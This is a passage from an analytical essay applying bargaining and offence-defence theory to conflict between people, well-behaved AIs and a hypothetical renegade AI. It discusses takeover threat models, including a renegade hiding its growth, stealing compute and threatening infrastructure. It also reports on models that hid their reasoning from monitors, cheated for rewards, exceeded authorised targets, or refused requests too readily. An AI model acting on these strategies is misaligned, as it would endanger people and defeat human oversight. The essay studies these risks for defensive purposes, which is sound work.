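A could try to pay B to wait. Suppose the resources produce 10 a year and both sides value next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 100. A could let B have all 10 in the first year. From the second year on, fighting would be worth nothing to B, so A could take everything. B would therefore get only 10 by waiting, compared with 30 by fighting now. In Fearon's model, this payment would keep the peace only if A's chance of victory rose from 60% to no more than about 68%. A deal can therefore be possible if A's power grows gradually, even when a sudden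 jump would rule it out.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that there is a significant risk that one will attack before a rival builds superintelligence. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares early deals to insurance, which people must buy before they know whose house lightning will strike. It describes a scenario in which nobody makes such deals, and it is too late to negotiate once one major power pulls ahead.

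A large advantage from striking first creates another commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 65 of the 100 at stake to prefer peace and B needs at least 45, so no split can satisfy both. The repeated trade that Salib and Goldstein rely on wouldn't help if the first attack could eliminate the victim. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

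The thing in dispute can also be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Similarly, an AI that obtains more computing power may then be able to insist on still more.

If a renegade AI is growing quickly, well-behaved AIs have a strong reason to attack it early, and the renegade has a strong reason to hide its growth. Its secrecy could prevent a war, but only by keeping the others from acting while they could still win. A breakdown in bargaining isn't always bad for people, because a deal may give a renegade the time it needs to grow.

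Fearon mentions that a rising power could avoid an early attack by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. A renegade could accept inspections and a cap on its computing power. But it would then have to trust the others not to delete it once it was weaker, so they would have a commitment problem too.

### Why war with AIs could be more likely

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to AIs that have roughly human-level power, can anticipate others' decisions and have goals that conflict with ours. It leaves out much stronger systems because they wouldn't bargain with us, just as people don't bargain with ants. The AIs wouldn't need a government to fight a war. A single system could act alone, many copies could act together, or AIs could start with labor strikes and later set up shared funds and their own police forces.

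Goldstein first considers disagreement about who would win. Multiple-choice tests of AI ability are a poor measure of military strength. People and AIs have never fought a war, the fighting might be mostly digital, and biological weapons might be useless against an AI. Developers also can't fully explain how their systems work or predict how they will behave in unfamiliar situations.

Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, because both sides could be equally uncertain. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect them to disagree. AIs and people may analyse evidence differently, each side may bluff, and many people may be overconfident. A leader who thinks AIs can only be obedient tools won't see a need to bargain with them.

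Goldstein expects commitment problems to be severe because AIs' power may grow quickly and unevenly. Developers will keep adding data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs may help to improve their successors. Some of the most important disputes would themselves be about power, since AIs would become stronger if they won the right to improve themselves and weaker if they accepted an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AIs.

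His third cause, a lack of focal points, concerns how far a war would escalate. A focal point is an option that people can agree on without discussion because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that armies often stop at shorelines or refrain from using nuclear weapons because each side expects the other to recognise the same limit.

Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. AIs may have no cities or civilians that people could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own. AI data centres may also be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill many people.

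Goldstein's proposed remedies follow from these causes.

- To reduce disagreement, governments and developers could measure militarily relevant abilities better, study how AI systems work, run war games and build AIs that analyse evidence more as people do.
- To limit sudden shifts in power, they could cap the growth of AI abilities and restrict the use of AIs to improve other AIs.
- To create focal points, they could separate civilian AIs from military ones, publish in advance what they would destroy in return for each kind of attack, or even give AIs a territory such as Antarctica.

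He also suggests giving AIs property rights and making them citizens of existing democracies or of a new democratic AI state, since democracies rarely fight each other. Building AIs with different designs could make it harder for them to join forces against people. Other countries could promise to intervene if AIs tried to take over a weak state.

Most of these measures would have to be in place before an AI escaped. Limits on developers wouldn't slow a renegade that was already acquiring computing power for itself. Giving it territory where it could build power plants and data centres could make matters worse, as the Finns feared with their islands. The promise to defend weak states is more relevant to a renegade, because it could make a quick takeover less attractive from the start.

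### Do more rational parties fight less?

Matthew Barnett gives the optimists' answer, which is that war is usually more costly, risky and wasteful than trade for rational parties that have enough information and can negotiate successfully. Economists often assume that people care nothing for strangers' goals, yet their models don't usually predict war, so Barnett concludes that an AI's having different goals isn't enough to make war likely. Barnett, who later worked at Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI, made the argument in a discussion of a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, under a post by Chris Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*.

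Barnett asks people to imagine genetically engineered humans, or human minds copied onto computers, becoming far more capable than everyone else. Most people he has asked expect these groups to trade with ordinary humans, often explaining that the groups would share our values. Barnett answers that in the economic models, the prospect of losses in war, rather than shared values, keeps the peace.

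The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that economists are still "pretty confused about war" and that their simplest model fails to predict the wars people have fought. He imagined AIs that think they have a 99% chance of winning and people who put their chance at 50%. Since these estimates add up to 149%, no deal would be possible unless war destroyed at least 49% of the prize. He also thinks people's concern for each other must explain some of the peace we have now.

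Fearon's own evidence somewhat supports Barnett. Leaders who reasoned well about private information should sometimes lower their estimate of their own chances when an opponent refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders doing this in a crisis. He suggests that states may disagree about their relative strength more because of mistakes in reasoning than because of military secrets. AIs that reasoned better might avoid some of those mistakes, but even perfect reasoning wouldn't make a growing power's promises credible.

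Peace could also come on very poor terms for humans. Barnett expects that, more or less by default, people will receive less than 1% of world income but live well, which he finds acceptable. But the bargaining model doesn't guarantee that they would live well, because their share depends on how much an AI would lose by fighting them, not on how much they need. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would occupy about 4% of the world's land, not counting any land for growing food. A 2% share would be enough only if the economy had grown enormously or people could buy what they needed from elsewhere.

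Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, worries more about mutual fear. He describes a situation in which people and an artificial general intelligence are each vulnerable to the other. The AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. Trying to control the AI could therefore cause the catastrophe that control was meant to prevent.

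Like the gunslingers, each side might attack because it cannot trust the other to leave it alone. Threatening to shut an AI down creates this risk, but people wouldn't necessarily be safer without the means to do so. If they gave those means up, a hostile AI would have less to fear, but it could also grow without resistance. A credible offer to spare an AI that surrendered might reduce its fear at less risk to people, though they would need a way to prove they would keep their word.

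### Can AIs prove what they will do?

AIs might be able to make more credible promises to each other than people can. Suppose two AIs face a prisoner's dilemma like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between people and AIs. Before deciding, each lets the other read its program, and each program cooperates only if the two are identical. If one AI changed its program to attack, the other would see the change and attack too. Neither gains by changing, so cooperation is stable even if they will never meet again.

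This works only if the program an AI shows is the one it runs. The AI could display harmless code while a different version controlled its weapons. Modern AI systems consist largely of billions of numerical weights, and having the weights is not enough to predict what a system will do. Showing them could also reveal military secrets.

*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that AIs could inspect each other's weights, hold some weights in joint custody or train a new AI together. It accepts that one side might secretly sabotage the new AI and that any method of checking would itself need checking. Its main reply is that verification only has to be good enough to make a deal worthwhile. In the earlier example, B gets 40 if A keeps its promise, 20 if A breaks it, and 30 from fighting now. B should therefore accept if it thinks A is at least 50% likely to keep its promise. If a broken promise would leave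 B with nothing, that likelihood has to be at least 75%.

A renegade would find it especially hard to provide this assurance. It could let others inspect one copy while hiding a second, and even an honest renegade might be unable to prove it had no other copy. Inspection is more useful among AIs whose developers and locations are known. It could help well-behaved AIs trust each other without giving them much reason to trust a renegade.

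### Racing to make threats

Agents that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. As before, A will accept any share above 50 and B any share above 30. If A irrevocably commits to rejecting anything below 69, B's best response is to take 31. B could instead commit first to rejecting anything below 49, which would leave A with 51. If both commit before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 118 and they fight.

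Bargaining can break down in a commitment race, where each side gains by committing first and so may commit before it knows much about its opponent. Faster thinking doesn't solve the problem, and could leave even less time for the sides to talk. Being able to read each other's code could also encourage threats, because a threat is more useful if the other side can verify it.

One defence is a policy of refusing unfair demands, whatever the other side has committed to. If A knows that B will never let it have more than 60, A gains nothing by committing to demand 69. But the two may disagree about what is fair, and if A sincerely thinks it deserves 65, a flat refusal by B leads to war.

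B could reduce the risk that an honest disagreement ends in war by sometimes accepting demands above 60. If it accepts a demand for 65 slightly less than two-thirds of the time, A gets a little under 60 on average, because a war is worth only 50 to A. A therefore gains nothing by asking for more than 60. B still has to be willing to fight some of the time.

A renegade AI might rig a power grid to fail automatically if anyone attacked the AI. Well-behaved AIs could discourage this with a known policy of refusing to give in to such threats, but the policy would work only if the renegade learned of it before making the threat and believed it. If the renegade had already made the threat, keeping to the policy could mean losing the grid.

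Some writers think advanced AIs would avoid both war and broken promises by merging. They would transfer their resources to a new AI that pursued a combination of their goals, with more weight for the side more likely to win a war. Once the originals had shut down, neither could break the deal. The AIs would still have to agree on the weights, and each might arm itself beforehand to get a larger one. They would also need to be sure that the new AI was the one they had agreed to build. A renegade might prefer merging to being destroyed, but a merger that satisfied every AI involved could still ignore human interests.

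### AIs trained on a world that does not respond

All these arrangements require AIs to understand how others will react to them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that the usual way of developing AI prepares systems poorly for this. Developers train systems on existing text, refine them using a fixed measure of success and test them on fixed sets of problems. The text, measure and problems don't change in response to what the system does.

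In the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker, a function P(s′|s,a) gives the chance of reaching situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. This function does not depend on the decision-maker's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. But after an AI system is released, people and other AIs see how it behaves and change what they do. The chances then depend on the system's policy, and the problem becomes a game with several players.

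Trivedi and colleagues imagine rival AIs booking restaurant tables in San Francisco. The AIs make false bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Each system does its job well, yet tables stand empty while hundreds of people cannot get a meal. The researchers call such strategies self-undermining because the more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern, the faster others adapt and the pattern disappears.

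Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly capable AI may be unable to predict all of this, because a powerful new system creates situations with no precedent, others may change their behaviour if they know it is predicting them, and the number of possible interactions becomes too large to calculate. These are good reasons to doubt that any AI could predict everyone's responses perfectly, but a renegade would only have to predict its opponents' responses better than they predicted its own.

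The argument also doesn't establish that present training produces uncooperative AIs. Trivedi and colleagues cite cases such as pricing programs that learned to keep prices high, but they don't compare AIs trained in the usual way with AIs trained among opponents that adapt. Human writing contains a great deal about negotiation and war, and an AI could learn from it. Other researchers, including Hammond and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), have studied how systems behave once others respond to them. Trivedi and colleagues say such work has had little influence on how developers train their main models.

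The researchers also argue that competition won't produce cooperation by itself. It tends to do so when the same parties meet repeatedly, can identify each other and can punish bad behaviour before it does too much damage. A renegade that changed its identity could escape a bad reputation, and one that expected to win with a single attack would have little reason to care about future dealings. The researchers recommend testing AIs against opponents that adapt and designing rules that make cooperation worthwhile for each participant.

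If they are right, an AI trained on a fixed world might underestimate how strongly others would resist it and start a war it would probably lose. Its methods of attack would also become less effective as defenders learned to recognise them. But AI systems can change in days, while organisations may take months. Adaptation would protect people only if the renegade couldn't do decisive damage first, or if other AIs could adapt as quickly as it did.

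## How far well-behaved AIs must outweigh renegades

A renegade that adapts quickly could still lose to a much larger force. Boaz Barak's optimism in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* depends on the AIs protecting people being far more powerful in total than those that would harm them.

### Relative and absolute power

Barak compares such an AI with North Korea. He calls its leader, Kim Jong Un, probably one of the most misaligned individuals who ever lived. The country has an estimated 50-plus bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Two hundred years ago, a state with these weapons might have ruled the world. Today, among much stronger countries, North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per head. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its relative rather than absolute power. He accepts that humanity would be doomed if there were only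 one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us.

Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to compute, the computing power that AIs run on. Compute can be used for attack, defence or neutral activities such as making a profit. Societies keep order now because they spend far more on policing, defence and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on doing harm. More intelligence makes each unit of resources more effective for both sides, so Barak expects order to last as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'.

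He adds that AI may help attackers more than defenders, which would change the ratio needed for safety. But he thinks this advantage must be finite, and he doubts that a lack of intelligence is what mainly holds attackers back. Greater intelligence would often have helped the victims of large attacks, such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11, more than the attackers. The attackers mostly failed to achieve their aims, and with greater intelligence they might have foreseen the results and not attacked. But an AI with better judgement could also wait until an attack would work.

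Barak expects damage to rise with an attacker's effort along an S-shaped curve. Suppose 5 units of effort would destroy 6% of what people have, 10 units would destroy 50%, and 20 units would destroy 94%. Small attacks do little damage. The last few per cent are very hard to destroy, so Barak thinks it would be extremely hard to wipe out humanity completely. But if AI made attackers twice as effective, 5 units of effort would destroy 50% instead of 6%. In the steep middle of the curve, a modest error about the safe ratio of well-behaved AIs to renegades could be catastrophic without causing extinction.

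The North Korean example supports Barak's claim that stronger neighbours can contain a hostile state. But North Korea built its nuclear weapons while its opponents were already much stronger, and those weapons now make it dangerous to attack. Its economy has grown slowly, and it can't copy itself. A renegade AI might start out just as outmatched but catch up much faster.

### A simple model of the balance

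Barak gives no figure for the safe ratio. A toy model with invented numbers can show what it depends on.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, with 95 devoted to defence and 5 controlled by a renegade. If each attacking unit cancels k defending units, defence holds as long as 5k is less than 95, so it fails once k reaches 19. At k = 10, the renegade cancels only 50 of the 95 defending units, which leaves the defenders a comfortable margin.

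Now suppose the renegade's compute doubles every 3 months and the defenders' every 12. After t months, the defenders' lead is

19 × 2<sup>t/12</sup> ÷ 2<sup>t/3</sup> = 19 × 2<sup>−t/4</sup>.

The lead halves every four months, so the two sides have equal compute after about 17 months. If each attacking unit cancels 10 defending units, the renegade only has to reduce the lead to 10 to 1, which takes less than four months. A larger starting lead gives the defenders more time, but not in proportion to its size.

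| Defending units that one attacking unit cancels | Defenders start with 95% of compute | Defenders start with 99% | Defenders start with 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 10 | 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 100 | no lead at the start | no lead at the start | 13 months |

Making the lead ten times larger makes it last about 13 months longer. The growth rates matter more, because if both sides grew equally fast, the lead would never shrink.

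Using a growth rate based on recent data for the defenders changes this calculation little. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. If the defenders' total compute also doubled every nine months instead of every twelve, their 19 to 1 lead would last 19 months instead of 17. Slowing the renegade's growth would gain them much more time.

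A renegade that doubled its compute every three months would have 16 times as much after a year. It could hardly get that much by buying a normal share of new chips, so it would probably have to take over machines that already belonged to others. Stealing compute from the defenders would weaken them as well as strengthen the renegade. If the defenders had 95 units and the renegade had 5, a theft of just over 4 units would cut the defenders' lead from 19 to 1 to 10 to 1.

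The model also assumes that the well-behaved AIs devote all their compute to defence and that none of them defects. The first assumption is unrealistic because some compute would go to Barak's third category, neutral activity. If well-behaved AIs had 95 units but used 85 of them for ordinary business, only 10 would be left for defence, a lead of 2 to 1, until they could switch the rest over. The strength of the defence would also depend heavily on which countries joined in. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so a defence without American machines could draw on little more than a quarter of it.

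Compute is also an imperfect measure of intelligence, because newer systems can do the same work with less of it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. If a renegade had the more efficient system and the defenders had only the older one, the defenders could outspend it 19 to 1 and still complete fewer than three times as many tasks.

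### How large the safe ratio might be

Commenters on Barak's essay mostly accepted that the balance between the two sides matters. One thought people could win a war even against a rogue AI substantially more capable than humans, although this would depend heavily on which AIs the defenders could use. The commenters doubted that defenders could count on a large enough lead.

One objection was that the defenders have to be ready in time to cope with every dangerous technology. If superintelligence produced ten such technologies within a few years, and the defenders had an independent 90% chance of coping with each, they would have only a 35% chance of coping with all ten.

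Barak took this objection to mean that attack has an infinite advantage over defence. The reader denied this, giving the example of an asteroid approaching Earth in 1825. Stopping it would have been possible in principle, but no amount of effort would have let people at that time do it in a few years. Barak answered that people could keep renegades at bay if well-behaved AIs dominated them completely, as the United States dominates North Korea but not Russia. He said he was not promising safety in general.

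This exchange is also relevant to Barak's rejection of Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that civilisation will by default be devastated once technology reaches some level. Barak believes that as long as aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover each dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. But an early discovery helps only if people finish preparing before a renegade makes the same discovery.

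Another reader asked about a biological attack. Barak, who acknowledged that he is not a biologist, thought that 5,000 experts trying to foresee and prevent whatever 50 hostile experts might do would have "a good shot". The reader thought that attackers could have an advantage of well over 100 to 1 for some period, though a third participant doubted that the proposed attack would work at all. If one attacking unit can cancel 100 defending units, even 99% of the world's compute is not enough for the defenders.

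They also disagreed about the top of the S-shaped curve. Barak guessed that destroying 99% of the population might be ten times as hard as destroying 90%, while the reader thought it would be closer to twice as hard. The reader added that if a renegade began with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of everyone else's, it would have about twice as much as all the survivors combined and could then outgrow them.

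Barak cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments could respond in time, since they mobilised quickly and imposed severe restrictions. One commenter answered that these measures worked only because the virus wasn't deadlier, and that fighting the pandemic cost far more than creating such a virus would have. Governments also used up public goodwill that they might need next time. The pandemic shows that societies can move neutral resources into defence quickly, but also suggests that attack can be much cheaper than defence.

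### Copying the renegade's strategy

A large lead in compute is less useful if the well-behaved AIs can't use their compute as effectively as the renegade uses its own. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined when they could match the renegade in this way.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof in game theory. In the board game Hex, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and an extra move in Hex never hurts. Christiano assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent one to gain about as much. Their influence has to be flexible, meaning useful for many purposes, because people don't yet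 know what they will want in the long run.

Suppose unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the unaligned AIs, and copy their strategy. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the unaligned AIs on average, leaving people with 99% of the influence. If an unaligned AI gets rich by starting companies, aligned AIs can start companies too and put the money in their users' accounts. As long as people are the majority, they can even copy a strategy of dealing only with those who share one's values.

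Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to plan around, though he doesn't think it is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, the most important being that people may learn to build very capable AIs without learning to align them. Somebody who wants to fill the universe with paperclips could then benefit from building a superintelligence that wants the same thing, while people who want anything else would have no equivalent strategy. Six of the other ten could matter in a conflict with a renegade.

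- People are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague or destroy ecosystems, and the threat would do much less damage if people made it against the AI.
- People can be manipulated. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its user wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing the user's mind.
- A minority can make threats that a majority can't copy. The 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of everything.
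- A reckless AI could use productive but dangerous methods that cautious AIs would avoid.
- Unaligned AIs may have goals that are easier to state precisely, which could help them agree on a compromise and act together.
- People want things other than influence. If the AI spent everything on gaining influence and people spent only a tenth of their resources on it, the AI's share might rise from 1% to about 10%.

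The remaining four are that values may change between generations, that institutions may pursue their own aims, that people may be easier to persuade of some ideas than others, and that our world may be one of many simulations.

Strategies that exploit fragility or rely on threats are the most serious problem for containment, because well-behaved AIs can't copy them even with more compute. Well-behaved AIs with a 999 to 1 lead still couldn't frighten a renegade by threatening an ecosystem it doesn't need. Christiano points out, however, that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority from carrying it out. Well-behaved AIs might destroy a renegade's laboratory before the renegade could make a plague, although they would have to find the laboratory first.

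Wei Dai argued that a well-behaved AI that follows its user's wishes, including mistaken ones, may perform worse than an unaligned AI that is free to plan as well as it can. People might also reject a winning strategy because they couldn't understand it. Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI that follows broad wishes, such as acquiring influence that the user can later use as they like. Such an AI, he said, would know as well as an unaligned one which resources were worth having. This reduces the disadvantage, but people would have to trust the AI with actions whose purpose they couldn't check.

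Another reader asked how the world would reach the 99 to 1 starting point. If researchers had solved alignment, there might be few unaligned AIs to worry about. If they hadn't, the unaligned AIs would probably end up with most of the resources. The assumption best fits a world where alignment mostly works but accidents and malicious people still produce the occasional renegade. Barak's argument is also most useful in that world.

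### The cost of good behaviour

Even in that world, well-behaved AIs may bear an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance that comes from keeping an AI safe and law-abiding. They may have to wait for permission, refuse some tasks, submit to monitoring and obey laws that a renegade ignores. This weakens the strategy-stealing assumption, because a well-behaved AI can copy a renegade's plan and still carry it out more slowly.

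In the toy model, if the defenders were 20% less effective, their lead would fall from 19:1 to about 15:1. If each attacking unit cancels 10 defending units, they would then lose their advantage in about two and a half months instead of nearly four. If they were 50% less effective, their lead would be 9.5:1, below the 10:1 they need, and defence would fail immediately.

The tax might be that large. Barak recommends always devoting a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to safety research, monitoring and other protective measures. He also says that monitoring an AI may take more resources than the AI's own work, which would leave less than half of the compute for that work. Some of the compute used for safety would strengthen the defence against renegades, though, so not all of it would be a handicap.

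Developers already accept delays and restrictions for safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic judged that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that, shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Meanwhile, Anthropic was updating its models in response to several complaints, including that they refused requests too readily.

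Limiting a powerful model to trusted testers doesn't necessarily weaken defenders. If the testers protect computer systems, they can use the model before attackers can. A model that refuses too many requests more clearly weakens defenders, because it may refuse to help them stop an attack.

Competition makes the tax harder to sustain. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and that, hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Executives may fear that restraint will lose them the lead, and if a company refuses work on safety grounds, a rival may simply take it.

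One of Barak's commenters agreed that things would probably be fine if power were spread across many projects and most superintelligences were aligned at any given time. But the commenter expected the most powerful ones to be misaligned, because misaligned AI is easier to build and companies that take alignment seriously will move somewhat more slowly. Barak replied that alignment will be crucial to making AIs useful, which gives companies a financial reason to spend more on it.

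OpenAI's marketing provides some support for Barak. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company describes the model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world, and says customers can delegate work to it with more confidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, did so in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. Astra was also much more capable, so better conduct did not require a weaker model in this case.

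But the test covers a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about. As one commenter pointed out, an AI that behaved well only to gain power could also be extremely useful until it turned against its users, so customers might reward it as much as a trustworthy one.

### Would the strongest AI be a defender?

Barak argues that a large number of well-behaved AIs can make up for a renegade's abilities. This is easier to believe if some of them are about as capable as the renegade. A hundred average chess players who vote on each move won't reliably beat a grandmaster. Some kinds of attack or defence may likewise depend more on the best idea than on the number of ideas.

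The leading public models were very close in capability in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. According to Epoch AI, the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap is about four months of progress. OpenAI closed most of that gap within days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described Fable 5.2 and the new GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index, though neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

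The order of the leading models depends on the test. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon not far behind. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of economically valuable work. Models that anyone can download were further behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in cybersecurity, the best of these matched the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

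If a copy of one of these public models became a renegade, it would face rivals of similar ability with vastly more compute, which is close to the situation Barak has in mind. A renegade built from a downloadable model would be at an even greater disadvantage, at least until it improved itself or obtained a better model.

A renegade from inside a leading laboratory could be much stronger than any of them. On 24 November, the Axios journalist Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's more than two dozen sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models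 were also behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and her article gave no score showing how large the gap was. Other evidence also points to a gap. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted an Anthropic report that called an unreleased system a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, but Anthropic's staff used the system heavily, and the company had no plans to release it. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. Many more minds had worked on the problem, but their number had not made up for the lack of one capable enough to solve it.

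The internal models also weaken Barak's argument that usefulness will push companies towards alignment. Customers can abandon a public product that behaves badly, but they never see a model that a company keeps for its own research. The company still has strong reasons to want reliable tools for its staff, but Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety. They described how reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, makes this choice harder. It is rapidly making models more capable, but also better at obtaining rewards by cheating.

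An escaped internal model would at first be at a serious disadvantage, because it would leave most of the laboratory's chips behind and the company would still have a copy to study. But the defenders would have to choose which AI to send against it. Public models might not be capable enough, and other copies of the escaped model might share its faults or goals. A rival company's internal model might be a better match, if that company was willing to use it outside its own laboratory and could keep it under control.

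Employees at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. This could deny powerful tools to criminals, but it would also leave banks, hospitals and governments defending themselves with AIs weaker than those most likely to produce a dangerous renegade. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. It had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Such a delay is an alignment tax, but it gives everyone else time to develop defences before the next model exists.

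## Where defence can keep up with attack

Time to prepare helps more against some attacks than others. Two equally intelligent AIs can get very different results if one must protect every computer in a hospital and the other must break into only one. Barak's argument therefore requires that well-behaved AIs can match a renegade's intelligence and that defence is about as easy as attack, or at least not so much harder that a small, outnumbered renegade wins.

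### Why equal intelligence can give unequal results

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that is very good at predicting how proteins behave but might still struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker AI. Finding a cure is a different problem from causing the harm, and may be much harder. A better AI also helps the defender less once a field approaches the limit of what any AI can do, because the attacker's AI will be close to that limit too.

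*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes measures of the offence-defence balance based on what each side spends, how much damage an attack does, and how difficult attack and defence are. Defenders spend more on computer security than attackers do. This may be because attack is easier, as some people conclude, or because defenders have more to lose. Attacks can be expensive too, and estimates of their cost vary widely.

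The balance between attack and defence is usually measured as a ratio. If a country needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this implies $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, which may not be true because the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

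In their first example, an army has to defend ten crossing points on a border against an invasion. Each crossing has room for 10,000 attackers. The attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they overcome. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly.

- With 10,000 troops on each side, each crossing has 1,000 defenders. The attackers all go to one crossing, lose 2,000 soldiers and get 8,000 through.
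- With 20,000 on each side, the attackers fill two crossings and get 12,000 through.
- With 50,000 on each side, each crossing has 5,000 defenders, enough to stop a full 10,000 attackers. Nobody gets through.

The armies are equal in all three cases. Growth helps the attackers at first because they can concentrate their forces on weak points, but eventually the defenders have enough troops to leave none.

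The same thing can happen with software. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the people responsible for the software haven't. If a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the defender will on average have found a fraction D/N of the attacker's flaws too. The attacker is left with

A × (1 − D/N)

zero days. For a program with ten flaws, this gives the following results when both sides make the same effort.

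| Flaws that each side finds | Zero days left to the attacker, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

This matters for Barak's argument because a large lead may not be enough by itself. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and defenders put in 19 times as much effort as a renegade. If they find 500 flaws and the renegade finds 26, the renegade will have about 13 zero days. The defenders are much safer with the same lead if they find 950 and the renegade finds 50, because it will then have only two or three.

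Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the attacker and defender search for flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. New code adds flaws, which helps the attacker. The researchers therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expect defenders to benefit if they can eventually find most flaws faster than programmers create them.

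More effort on both sides doesn't always help the defender in the end. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship and the ship fires 10 interceptors, two missiles get through on average. With 100 of each, the average is 20. The ship can't block every path, because that many interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain.

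### Whether the defence is ready in time

Even a defence that would work is useless if it arrives after the attack. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between two AIs. Each must go through a take-off of length TT before it can start to prepare, and the defender's take-off begins later than the attacker's by a lag, LT. After take-off, the attacker needs time AT to plan and carry out its attack, and the defender needs time DT to put its defence in place.

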